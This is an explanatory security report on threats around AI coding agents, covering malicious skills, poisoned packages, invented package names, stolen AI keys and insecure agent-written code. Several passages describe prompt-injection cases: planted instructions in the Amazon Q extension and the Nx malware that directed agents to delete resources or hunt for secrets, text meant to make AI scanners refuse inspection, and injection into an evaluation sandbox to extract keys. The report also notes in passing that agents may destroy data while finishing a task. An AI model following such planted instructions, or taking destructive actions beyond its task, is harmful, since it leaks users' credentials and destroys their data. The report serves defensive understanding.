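Some extensions are malicious from the start, like poisoned packages in ordinary software registries. The attacker only needs a user to install the extension and doesn't have to find a flaw in the agent. In 2025, Zak Cole, a developer of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, lost the contents of a crypto wallet after installing a malicious extension for Cursor. Lazzaro points out that any malicious software could have done the same.

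Malicious skills can carry code, but unlike older malware, their text can also direct the agent. Defences that separate trusted instructions from outside data fail against them, because a skill consists of instructions written by a stranger, and a malicious one may contain only a few harmful lines among many useful ones.

In February 2026, researchers documented the first coordinated campaign to target users of Claude Code and OpenClaw with malicious skills, of which there were more than 30. In June, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, described a fake "DeepSeek-Claw" skill that led developers and their agents through a malicious installation, according to *SKILLLITE* (2026).

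Four studies scanned marketplaces and then had people check what the scans flagged: *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), *Technical Report* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), *MalSkills* (2026), and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026).

| Study | Skills scanned | How people confirmed malice | Confirmed malicious | Share |
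|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Ran suspects in a sandbox with decoy credentials; two reviewers had to agree | 157 | 0.16% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Manually checked some of the flagged skills | 76 | 1.9% |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 | Two reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements | 400 | 0.27% |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 | Two reviewers; disputed cases not counted | 131 | 0.10% |

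These shares are minimums, since a skill that the first scan missed never reached a reviewer. In a laboratory test, the detector used by Etteib and colleagues caught only about half of the malicious skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran each suspect skill for at most 60 seconds, then re-examined 413 of those they had not confirmed. About 2% were attacks they had missed, and 93% contained dormant triggers that had not activated in time. The study does not establish how many of those with dormant triggers would have done harm. If all of them would have, the true share would be about 4%.

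The shares also depend heavily on where and when researchers looked. ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw skills, supplied 230 of the 400 malicious skills in *MalSkills*. A few prolific attackers can change the numbers quickly. One was responsible for 54% of the cases that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and traced them to a few large campaigns, which mostly used familiar supply-chain methods.

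This may help to explain a much higher estimate from Cisco, cited in *SKILLLITE*, that attackers had planted more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, about 20% of the marketplace. That implies a total of roughly 4,000 skills, close to the number that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned, yet they found critical problems of any kind in only 534. The two counts may differ in date or definition, but either way, 20% is a poor guide to marketplaces in general.

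### Harmful intent and careless design

Studies often report much larger percentages when they count all risky skills, not only deliberately malicious ones. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) scanned 31,132 skills and found vulnerabilities in 26.1%, but its method did not distinguish deliberate vulnerabilities from accidental ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk, which sells security scanning, found at least one critical problem in 13.4% of skills, about seven times the share they confirmed as malicious.

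One of the malicious skills that Etteib and colleagues found was described as a secure way to back up credentials, but it sent the user's private keys to an attacker. Skills can also put users at risk through careless design. A skill might tell the agent to print a password where others can see it. The social network Moltbook gave agents a skill that regularly fetched new instructions from its website, so anyone who controlled the site could have redirected the agents of its 1.5 million users.

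Intent can be hard to establish even for experts. Of the 359 flagged skills that Etteib and colleagues reviewed, 131 were malicious, 80 were security testing tools with both legitimate and malicious uses, and 27 were false alarms. The two reviewers could not settle the other 121. The study's reported precision of 83% excludes the disputed skills and the security tools.

Automatic scanners disagree even more. The marketplaces' own scans flagged between 6% and 46.8% of skills, according to Holzbauer and colleagues. When five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills, at least one flagged 8,402, but all five flagged only 33. Scanners also miss real attacks. *MalSkills* found 262 of its 400 malicious skills in three marketplaces that claimed to run security checks.

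Holzbauer and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by checking whether a flagged skill made sense alongside the rest of its project. Only 15 of 2,887 flagged cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The sample excluded ClawHub, where other studies found many of the confirmed attacks. An AI model made most of the judgements, and an attacker could try to pass the check by building a respectable-looking project around a harmful skill.

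An agent may do little to stop a malicious skill once someone installs it. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports a laboratory test of 2,826 skills written as attacks. They succeeded about 96% of the time on Gemini's command-line agent and 72% to 74% of the time on Qwen Code. In August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Vercel and the maker of Cursor published a common plugin format that lets developers package an extension once for several agents. Attackers could use the format to package malicious extensions in the same way.

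The number of people harmed by malicious skills is unknown. The marketplace studies count only the skills, and download totals are a poor substitute for victim counts because attackers can inflate them, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn.

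## Supply-chain attacks through developers and their AI tools

Developers install far more ordinary packages than skills, and attackers were poisoning packages long before coding agents existed.

### Why one package reaches many victims

Anyone who installs the date library also installs the packages it depends on, often without knowing their names. Build pipelines may fetch new versions automatically, so a malicious release can run in thousands of places before anyone has read it. Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that neither npm nor PyPI, the main registry for Python software, reviews a first-time publisher's uploads.

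Attackers can use stolen credentials to spread an attack to more packages. Suppose a developer who maintains a calendar package runs a poisoned version of the date library. If the malware copies that developer's publishing credential, the attacker can poison the calendar package too, and then steal from its users.

Coding agents add to the problem in two ways. They choose and install packages themselves, so a person may never check what they install. Malware can also use an agent on a machine it has already infected.

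### The Amazon Q extension, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is Amazon's coding assistant. Its add-on for the VS Code editor had nearly one million installs when an intruder added malicious code to its public source code on 13 July 2025, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*. Amazon unknowingly released the altered code four days later, as version 1.84.0. The malicious code included a written instruction for an AI agent to delete files and cloud resources. According to Tenable's vulnerability record *CVE-2025-8217*, the code was meant to pass this instruction to Amazon Q's command-line agent whenever the add-on started.

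According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a GitHub token in the extension's build configuration had broader permissions than it should have. The intruder used the token to change the extension's source code, and the next release automatically included the change.

The attack failed because a syntax error in the intruder's code stopped the request from reaching the agent. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says the code changed nothing in its customers' systems. It replaced the credential, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean version, 1.85.0. The one million figure includes everyone who had installed the add-on, some of whom may never have received the altered version. Still, six days passed between that version's release and the first sign that anyone had noticed a problem, so a correctly written attack would have had plenty of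 time to work.

### The Nx packages, August 2025

Nx is a build system, mainly for JavaScript projects, with about six million installs a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm, where they stayed up for four hours. According to the Nx team's account, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), a job in Nx's build pipeline treated text from an outsider as part of a command, much as a website open to SQL injection does. The attackers used this flaw to steal the credential for publishing Nx.

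When someone installed an affected version, the malware collected credentials and posted them in a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and prompted any it found to search the machine for sensitive files. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) called it one of the first documented supply-chain attacks to misuse victims' AI tools in this way.

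The AI search worked badly. In *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, the security company Wiz analyzed leaked data from more than a thousand victims. About half of all victims had at least one of the three tools. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini refused less often, but its default restriction to the project folder blocked almost a quarter of its searches. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

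Overall, the AI tools helped steal data in fewer than a quarter of cases. The roughly 20,000 files leaked this way contained fewer than 100 distinct working credentials. Across the whole attack, more than 1,700 users had secrets exposed. Over 2,000 of those secrets were verified, so the malware's ordinary code must have collected at least 95% of the verified secrets.

The first leak led to a second, in which attackers used stolen GitHub credentials to make public more than 6,700 private repositories belonging to at least 480 accounts. Wiz found thousands of valid credentials in those repositories. GitHub had removed the original leaked files by then, but almost 90% of the GitHub tokens in them still worked more than a day later. That share fell to about 5% after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, most of which had not known they were affected.

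The Nx team has since replaced its long-lived npm credential with trusted publishing, the pipeline-based method that Cline also adopted after its compromise in 2026. A person must now approve every Nx release, and all outside contributors need approval before their changes can start the pipeline. The malicious versions lacked the signed record of origin that genuine Nx releases carry. This helped the team recognise the attack, but npm still let people install them.

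### TeamPCP, 2026

TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780, is a criminal group that emerged in late 2025. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) describes it as a loose collection of people from several gangs and reports that it is blamed for the longest run of software supply-chain attacks on record. The group uses credentials stolen through one poisoned tool to poison others.

In late March 2026, TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising several widely used projects, according to the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The projects included Trivy, a vulnerability scanner; tools from the security company Checkmarx; and LiteLLM, which connects applications to more than 100 language models. *TeamPCP Targets Telnyx Package in Latest Software Supply Chain Attack* (Poireault, 2026) reported that by 27 March the group had also poisoned a Python package from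 the communications company Telnyx. The malware stole cloud keys and GitHub tokens from build pipelines, and TeamPCP made money from these credentials through partnerships with ransomware and extortion gangs.

In these attacks, AI software was mainly a target. LiteLLM was attractive to attackers because it often runs in environments that also hold the keys for several AI services and sometimes a company's cloud credentials. Google described the methods as "traditional supply chain tactics".

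In May, someone published the source code of TeamPCP's worm, Shai-Hulud, which spreads by adding itself to packages whose maintainers' credentials have been stolen. TeamPCP then offered $1,000 to whoever carried out the largest supply-chain attack with it. The same month, the group claimed to have compromised at least 3,800 of GitHub's own repositories after a GitHub developer installed a poisoned extension.

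By September, TeamPCP was using the tools around coding agents more directly. Google reported on 8 September that the group had carried out large-scale compromises across PyPI, npm and Docker Hub, a registry for ready-to-run software. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the group published altered copies of MCP servers and added malicious code to repositories that AI assistants download. Some of its malware also contained text probably meant to make AI-based security scanners refuse to examine it.

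The malware also placed files in the hidden folders that AI coding assistants use within a project. Coker (2026), in *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, explains that this helped it avoid detection, since developers expect to find unfamiliar files there. Such folders can also hold settings and instructions that an agent loads automatically, so a planted file could also affect what the agent does. The group sold the AI credentials it collected to other criminals.

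Google also found that some of the altered packages passed automated trust checks. TeamPCP had stolen credentials from the pipelines that publish software, so it could release its own versions through the projects' trusted channels. Checks on a package's origin can establish which channel it came through, but not whether someone has tampered with that channel. These packages probably carried the kind of signature whose absence helped expose the Nx attack.

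Trusted publishing can also have flaws. In October 2026, a security company found that a weakness in npm's version had left more than 1,500 packages open to attackers (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*).

#### How much harm TeamPCP did

Australian police estimate that TeamPCP's code "potentially compromised" more than 1,000 organisations and enabled the theft of over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. They put the victims' clean-up costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. These figures come from a press conference on 27 August, transcribed in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026). The Record's *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* names the European Commission and GitHub among the victims.

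Some larger figures are counts of possible exposure. *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026), by the security company CloudSEK, presents its count of 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines as a reconstruction of who may have been exposed in the LiteLLM attack. KrebsOnSecurity, citing CloudSEK, reported that the attack had harvested secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. However, a pipeline could have had an affected package without running it, and malicious code that did run may not have stolen every credential it could reach.

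At the press conference, an FBI official said the companies behind the affected tools had reduced the risk, but some malicious copies might still exist. Removing a package does not cancel credentials already copied from the machine. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), an alert issued on 2 July, advises organisations to replace any credentials the malware could have reached, because other criminals may use them long after the original attack. In late July, GitHub added a three-day delay before its update tool fetches new package versions.

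Police in Western Australia arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August and charged them with a combined 14 offences. Police allege that both were members of the group and have not ruled out further arrests. The worm's code is already public, and Google expects other attackers to imitate the group's methods.

AI may also have helped people like these build their attacks. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security who has followed TeamPCP closely, told KrebsOnSecurity that language models had greatly narrowed the gap between reading about a technique and using it at scale. This is his opinion about attackers in general, and it doesn't show how much AI helped write TeamPCP's own malware.

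### Package names that models invent

When asked for code, AI models sometimes recommend a package that does not exist. In a technique called slopsquatting, an attacker registers the invented name and can deliver malware to any person or agent that installs the package. The attacker does not have to break into an existing project or contact the victim.

Churilov tested how often models invent package names, using programming questions from an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues. In April 2026, five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek produced almost 200,000 responses in Python and JavaScript. Churilov checked the suggested names against the live registries in November and counted a name as invented if no such package had existed when the model produced it.

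In Churilov's tests, models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names they mentioned, and 2.2% to 3.4% of responses contained at least one invented name. Among models released up to mid-2024, Spracklen and colleagues had found that an average of 5.2% of mentions were invented for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source models. The best recent model was about level with the best one in the earlier study. DeepSeek V3.2, the one open model Churilov tested, invented 4.8% of the names it mentioned, so it did not show the large gap that had separated open models from commercial ones.

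All five models had 104 invented package names in common. One malicious package could therefore reach users of several companies' models, although registry rules prevent outsiders from claiming some of the names. Churilov first counted 127 shared names, but 26 of those were correct references to real packages. An automated count can easily make this mistake because a Python package and the module a program imports from it can have different names.

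Only about 1% of the invented names were registered within six months. Churilov's own list of names was accidentally public during that time, but published names were registered at the same rate as unpublished ones. The data rule out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points from publication.

As a rough illustration, suppose 3% of responses contain an invented package name and someone registers 1% of those names within six months. About three responses in 10,000 would then recommend a package that did not exist at the time but was later registered. Most of those packages might be harmless, but attackers would presumably choose the names that models suggest most often, so the risk could be higher than this average.

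At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had been used for malicious packages, which the registries later removed. After the test, someone registered another of the names and published malware under it. Attackers may have chosen some of these names for other reasons, such as their resemblance to a popular package. The findings include no documented case of someone installing malware because a model had invented the package's name.

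The test also differs from how coding agents work, because the models wrote code without trying to install anything. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can correct itself, but once an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no error. The tested models are also older than today's leading ones, which may invent names less often.

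### Has AI reduced scrutiny of dependencies?

In its September report, Google said that AI assistants had sped up software development and that this had "likely" reduced developers' scrutiny of dependencies, the outside packages that a program uses. The available studies look at which packages agents choose, not at whether developers check packages less carefully after they start using agents.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) examined 117,062 changes to dependencies in public projects, of which 53,277 were in pull requests written by agents. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a known vulnerability in 2.5% of cases, against 1.6% for humans. Replacing the vulnerable versions that agents chose also required a move to a new major version more often, in about 37% of cases compared with 13% for humans, and such a move can break existing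 code.

This supports Google's claim only indirectly. Agents and humans may have worked on different kinds of projects, and the comparison does not show how closely anyone reviewed the changes. Most known vulnerabilities are also accidental flaws, so the result is weak evidence on whether agents are more likely to install deliberately malicious packages.

Agents also tend to pick outdated versions, according to *YUL* (2026), which presents a system that blocks such versions. In tests where an agent had chosen an old version, the system moved it to the latest release in 39 of 42 runs with Claude Opus and 52 of 54 with a DeepSeek model. Updating fixes known vulnerabilities, but it can also increase exposure to an attack like TeamPCP's, which puts malicious code in the newest release and which an agent using an older version may avoid.

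The cases themselves provide another test of how much AI mattered.

| Case | Did the way in depend on AI? | Did the harm depend on AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | No. The intruder used a credential with excessive permissions. | No harm is known. The planned deletion relied on an agent, but ordinary code could also have deleted files. |
| Nx | No. The attackers used a flaw in an ordinary build pipeline. | Very little. Ordinary code collected nearly all of the stolen credentials. |
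| TeamPCP | Not in the March attacks, which used poisoned packages and malicious pull requests. | Partly. AI tools were valuable targets and offered new places to hide, but most of the theft used older methods. |
| Cline | Very probably. An agent appears to have followed a planted issue. | No. An ordinary package update installed the unwanted software. |
| Invented package names | Yes. A model has to suggest the name. | There is no documented victim. |

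Developers would have had little chance of stopping the Amazon Q, Nx or TeamPCP attacks even if they had been more careful. The altered software arrived under a familiar name, usually as a routine update from a project its users already trusted, and few people read the code of every update. Less scrutiny could still have increased the number of victims by causing poisoned versions to be installed sooner or more often. The published victim counts don't show whether this happened, because they don't separate installations by agents from those by people.

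## Stolen AI keys and accounts

Some of the credentials that TeamPCP sold to other criminals gave access to AI services. They included API keys, which the provider uses to identify the customer to bill, and session tokens, which keep a person logged in to a website. Anyone who copies a working session token can use the account without entering the password or passing a second login check. In the date-library example, the maintainer's laptop probably holds an API key or a session token, because the coding agent needs one to reach its model.

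The security company Sysdig reported in 2024 that thieves were running language models on other people's accounts, a practice it called LLMjacking. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) describes some thieves who wanted free AI for themselves and others who sold access to people banned by providers or living in countries under sanctions. The incentive to steal access has grown since then because heavy use of frontier models is expensive.

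### Loot, compute and cover

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on people who had used Claude for crime, espionage and other abuse, lists three things that a thief gains from an AI credential:

- loot, because stolen keys and accounts have a resale value;
- compute, because the thief can run work on the model while the owner pays;
- cover, because the activity appears to come from the owner.

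Criminals have long used stolen cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency, which adds to the victim's costs gradually. With stolen access to AI services, they can run up a large bill within hours.

*The Rise of LLMJacking* (Romano, Starks and colleagues, November 2026) described cases of hijacked AI access investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day in some incidents and totalled as much as $1 million at some organisations, according to *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (Lakshmanan, 2026). *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that attackers sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours in one attack. In another, a service sold unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month and left a victim company with almost $1 million in costs.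 The security company CrowdStrike saw nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes in a May 2026 case, according to Business Standard (2026).

Companies usually call in investigators after serious incidents, so these figures are a better guide to the worst losses than to typical ones. Individuals can lose a lot too. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who received a $25,000 bill in April for AI use they had not authorised.

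A company can receive such a bill even if it doesn't use AI. In several of Mandiant's cases, thieves broke into a cloud account and switched on AI services that the owner had never activated. Thieves may also rent hardware. SiliconANGLE reports that in April 2026, an attacker used an exposed GitHub token to rent graphics processors at a victim's expense.

### Where the keys come from

Anthropic says fraudulent resellers most often get stolen access from legitimate customers who accidentally left keys or session tokens in public code, mobile apps, websites or chatbots. Criminals search these places constantly.

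Other keys come from infostealers, malware that copies saved logins from a computer. In August 2026, someone released data from 5,871 infected machines for free on a Telegram channel. Criminal vendors give away such samples to attract paying customers. Okta, which sells login security, searched the data and found 561 Anthropic session tokens, 164 of which had not expired, and 24 working API keys for four AI services.

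Okta's conclusion that most of the infected machines held AI-related session tokens depends on counting Google's tokens, which give access to all of Google's services, not just its AI. Google tokens were on 4,144 of the machines, while Anthropic tokens were on 404, or about 7%. Even an unexpired token may be useless if the provider has cancelled it.

Makers of infostealers have started to target coding agents. Gen Digital, a security company, found that the makers of an infostealer called CallbackBeaver had added Cursor and Claude to the list of programs whose data it collects. Coding agents keep valuable data in predictable places, sometimes unencrypted, so the malware can steal it by copying a few more files, without needing a new way into the computer or a flaw in the agent.

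Criminals also use fake coding tools to get their malware installed. *Fake Claude Code, Real Malware* (Vincent and Rousseau, 2026) describes a campaign that used 88 web domains to impersonate Claude Code and other developer tools. Its malware looked for API keys belonging to coding assistants such as Cline. Enterprise Security Tech lists 15 AI coding plugins that sent their users' API keys to a remote server. When users paid for an upgrade, the server sent them a working key that may have belonged to another victim.

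Attackers also steal credentials through poisoned packages. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that credentials stolen by worms such as Shai-Hulud could supply resellers for years.

### Brokers, resellers and buyers

Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that Google has begun to see a division of labour between criminals who break in and those who resell the access. The resellers run gateways, which Google calls "LLM Mixers", that pool stolen keys and use them to serve customers' requests. Unit 42 says similar services, which it calls transfer stations, can generate tens of millions of requests a day.

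Some cheap access does not depend on stolen keys. A service called Poison Claude sold access to Claude models by collecting the free credits that Amazon's cloud division gives new customers, according to Kirk. A configuration error by its operators revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. Okta has seen discounts of 70% to 90% on such markets. Some sellers have professional-looking websites, so buyers may not realise they are breaking the provider's terms.

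Poison Claude's operator could see every customer's prompts, according to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026). If the customer was a developer using a coding agent, those prompts would include source code and possibly credentials the agent had come across.

The customers include criminals who want AI for their attacks, people who want a discount, and people who cannot buy access where they live. Kirk considers it highly probable that people in China use such services to get around regional restrictions.

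### GTG-50021, a reseller that robbed its customers

Anthropic gives GTG numbers to groups that it catches misusing AI. One of them, GTG-50021, whose members spoke Russian and Ukrainian, advertised cheap access to Claude but sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

Anthropic describes a similar scheme in which websites offered discounted access to several companies' models and persuaded visitors to install fake versions of popular tools, including Claude Code. The malware stayed on the victim's machine and kept looking for new logins. If a provider noticed the theft and reset the account, the criminals could steal the new session as soon as the victim logged in again. Victims need to remove the malware, or use a clean machine, before they replace their credentials.

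### GTG-50020 and the search for an unreleased model

GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking criminal group that used to break into hotel booking and financial technology companies. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, through extortion or a sale.

GTG-50020 then targeted the AI industry. It used prompt injection to extract credentials from one AI vendor's automated evaluation sandbox, including the vendor's keys for several AI providers. The sandbox met all three conditions that make an injection dangerous.

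GTG-50020 switched to the vendor's keys and used them to continue attacking the vendor and unrelated targets. In a follow-on campaign, it attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days, though it did not necessarily breach them all. It reused a method that had already worked, adapting it slightly to each target.

The group's stated goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed. Outside companies were a logical place to look because some of them evaluate models or have vetted access to restricted ones. The group had still obtained keys that let it run attacks at somebody else's expense.

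Anthropic says that in these cases thieves took the keys from its customers and never broke into its own systems. It has an interest in saying so, but Google and Okta also trace most of the thefts they describe to customers' accounts and computers.

### How large the market is

Average prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled during 2026, according to a September report by Google, covered in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026). These included accounts for Gemini, Claude and the coding tools Cursor Pro and Devin. Google attributes the increase to sharply rising demand. Prices could also have risen because providers were banning more accounts, or because sellers were offering more expensive subscriptions.

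Stolen access can still be very cheap. *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, a Chinese-language article by 龙, reports that John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told the Financial Times about discounts of up to 97%. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. That price could double several times and still be far below the official one.

Coker reports that Google also found a server managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets. Its dashboard let the operators organise the secrets and check whether they worked. The total includes keys for cloud services as well as AI services, so it overstates the number of stolen AI keys. It may also overstate the number of victims, since one company can lose many secrets. The server is still good evidence that at least one group collected credentials on a large scale.

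Kasada, which sells protection against automated abuse, reports a much steeper rise. On the criminal marketplaces it monitors, sales of paid AI accounts rose from an average of six a day to 3,845 a day in the first quarter of 2026, while supply stayed roughly flat. If both figures are right, most of the accounts for sale had previously gone unsold. Because sales started so low, the 640-fold increase is a poor measure of how fast the whole market grew.

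Rapid7, another security company, warns that the wider criminal market for AI is volatile and full of hype, and that many of its services are short-lived or deceptive. GTG-50021's fake Claude fits that description. An advertisement for stolen access is therefore weak evidence that the seller has that access.

### Tracing attacks and banning accounts

An account name in an AI provider's records is weak evidence of who carried out an attack, because the attacker may have used a stolen key. In that case the records point first to the key's owner, who is also a victim. Resellers make the records harder to interpret, since many unrelated customers may send requests through one stolen key, and a gateway may spread one customer's requests across many keys.

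Stolen keys only partly hide the attackers who use them. Anthropic linked activity on stolen keys to particular groups, and its report lists internet addresses and other traces the groups left. Investigators can compare these traces across accounts, even when the account names are misleading.

Bans are also less effective against stolen accounts. Banning an account that a criminal opened removes the criminal's access, but banning a stolen one cuts off the paying customer who owns it, and the criminal can move to another key. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider bans the account they sold. Bans still interrupt attacks and use up the sellers' stock, but a provider also has to find the people and infrastructure behind the accounts.

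When some providers detect abuse, they log the affected user out and remove the payment card from the account, according to Okta. This can limit the owner's losses without closing the account.

No AI provider can ban an attacker who runs an open-weight model on stolen hardware. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects UNC6508, an alleged China-linked espionage group, of running such models inside victims' cloud accounts. The group's requests would not pass through a commercial AI service that could monitor them.

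### What key owners can do

A spending limit is the most direct protection against a large bill. A thief spending $100,000 a day would reach a $500 limit in about seven minutes, but the owner's own work would then stop too. Giving each project its own key and limit keeps one theft from stopping all of the owner's work.

Owners should check that their spending limit is a hard one. Some Google Cloud customers set strict spending caps, but the system raised them automatically as thieves ran up charges, according to Tech Newsday's *Google Cloud users report API key abuse leading to massive AI bills*. An account could qualify for a higher tier after $1,000 of total use and 30 days of activity, and the higher tiers allowed spending of $20,000 to $100,000. The automatic increases were meant for growing businesses.

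Owners can also make a stolen key less useful. Some services let them restrict a key to certain models, or to requests from the company's own network addresses. Okta recommends replacing permanent keys with access tokens that expire quickly, and keeping the longer-lived credential that renews them in a password manager or the computer's protected storage. Quick expiry works well against leaks in public code, because an expired token no longer works. It helps less if malware is still on the machine and can collect each new token.

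Stronger login checks do not stop a thief who already has a working session token. A newer method ties the session to one device, so a copied token does not work elsewhere. Chrome has supported this on Windows since March 2026, but each website must also add support.

Alerts should cover sudden rises in use, requests from unfamiliar places and any AI service switched on without approval. Google's investigators advise treating the last as a critical security incident. Hultquist warns that thieves have a good chance of going unnoticed just after a company introduces AI, when everyone expects use to rise. During that period, an alert based on each key's expected workload would be more useful than one based on the company's total bill. Because losses can mount within minutes, the alert should also be able to suspend the key automatically.

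Developers should buy AI access only from the provider or an authorised seller, and download coding tools from their makers' sites. Anyone who has used an unofficial reseller should assume it may have copied their prompts and any credentials in them. If they also installed the reseller's software, every login on that machine may be at risk, including those unrelated to AI.

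## Insecure code, leaked secrets and harmful actions without an outside attacker

A coding agent can do harm even when nobody is attacking it. It may write code that contains vulnerabilities, put a working credential into code that its user then publishes, or destroy data while trying to finish a task. Filters that look for text planted by an attacker don't prevent these harms.

### Code that works but is not secure

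In 2021, Pearce and colleagues found that roughly 40% of suggestions from GitHub Copilot, which then only completed code, were vulnerable in situations where security mattered. By 2025, researchers were testing whether agents could make secure changes to real projects, but each benchmark was limited in task size, programming languages or types of vulnerability.

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier models 450 tasks in seven languages, based on 150 real vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, they removed the code that had contained it and asked the model to write that code again, once as a function, once as a whole file and once as a larger part of the project. The specifications described what the software should do but did not mention security. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help or internet access. Hidden tests checked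 whether the code worked and whether a known attack on it succeeded.

Five of the six models produced working code on about 90% of tasks, and the sixth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did so on 73.6%. Far fewer answers both worked and resisted the attack. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share, at 25.1%, and Kimi K3 had the lowest, at 16.4%.

Wu and colleagues then added a sentence to each task asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities, and reran four of the models.

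| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 87.6% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 70.4% | 19.1% |

For three of the models, the security reminder made the code much more secure and hardly reduced how often it worked. These models were evidently capable of writing more secure code than they did unprompted. Asking for secure code is therefore worthwhile, but the code still needs checking, because most answers failed even with the reminder.

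These scores do not estimate how much everyday agent-written code is vulnerable, because every task involves a spot where a vulnerability is known to be likely, and the researchers favoured difficult cases and severe types of flaw. The tests could also miss vulnerabilities, since an answer counts as secure if it resists the attacks they include. Several of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Qwen3.8-Max helped to write the tests and specifications. There is no obvious sign that these connections helped the model, which finished third on the combined score.

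Surrounding code may be part of the problem. The models' combined scores were at least as high when they rebuilt a large part of a project as when they filled in one function, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose to nearly a third. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to reproduce the original, vulnerable design when it fills a gap in existing code. Their experts examined 120 failures and found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the flaw.

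*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) studies how the security of existing code affects the code that agents add. Its experiments indicate that a model's skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities is separate from the security of the code it writes, so a model that does well in hacking tests may still write insecure code. Letting an agent read more of the project may not be enough to make its code secure either. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) notes that developers of methods for choosing an agent's context have focused almost entirely on making the code work, and cites an earlier finding that such methods improve correctness more than security.

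### Why passing tests does not show security

Ordinary tests use the inputs a program's developers expect, but security depends on how the program handles inputs an attacker chooses. A new function in the date library could read valid dates correctly but crash on a malformed one, and the tests would all pass if none of them included a malformed date.

Wu and colleagues describe a case in which Kimi K3 had to rebuild a Java component that imports settings from an uploaded archive. The model read eleven related files, wrote 207 lines of code, created 33 checks of its own, and fixed a problem with corrupt archives. The component passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi K3 had used a standard file-reading library in its default mode, in which an uploaded file determines what kinds of object the program creates, and an attacker can exploit this. Fable 5 and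 GPT-5.6 Sol used the same library's restricted mode and passed all the tests.

The developer would have had no warning, because the feature worked and the agent had tested it thoroughly. About 72% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working answers still contained the vulnerability.

The six models did best on flaws that careful programming prevents. On memory safety tasks, where the usual defence is a check next to the vulnerable code, 34.3% of their answers both worked and were secure. The models did worst where security depended on an unwritten policy. Only 0.7% of answers succeeded on tasks where the program had to withhold sensitive information, and 2.4% where it had to refuse to contact certain addresses on a stranger's behalf. The reminder barely helped with these two groups, though they cover only 15 of the 150 vulnerabilities. A developer can therefore do more by stating the policy, such as which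 users may see which records, than by asking for security in general.

### How agents compare with human programmers

Wu and colleagues did not test human programmers, but the original version of each project contained the flaw, so its developers, presumably human in most cases, had made the same mistake.

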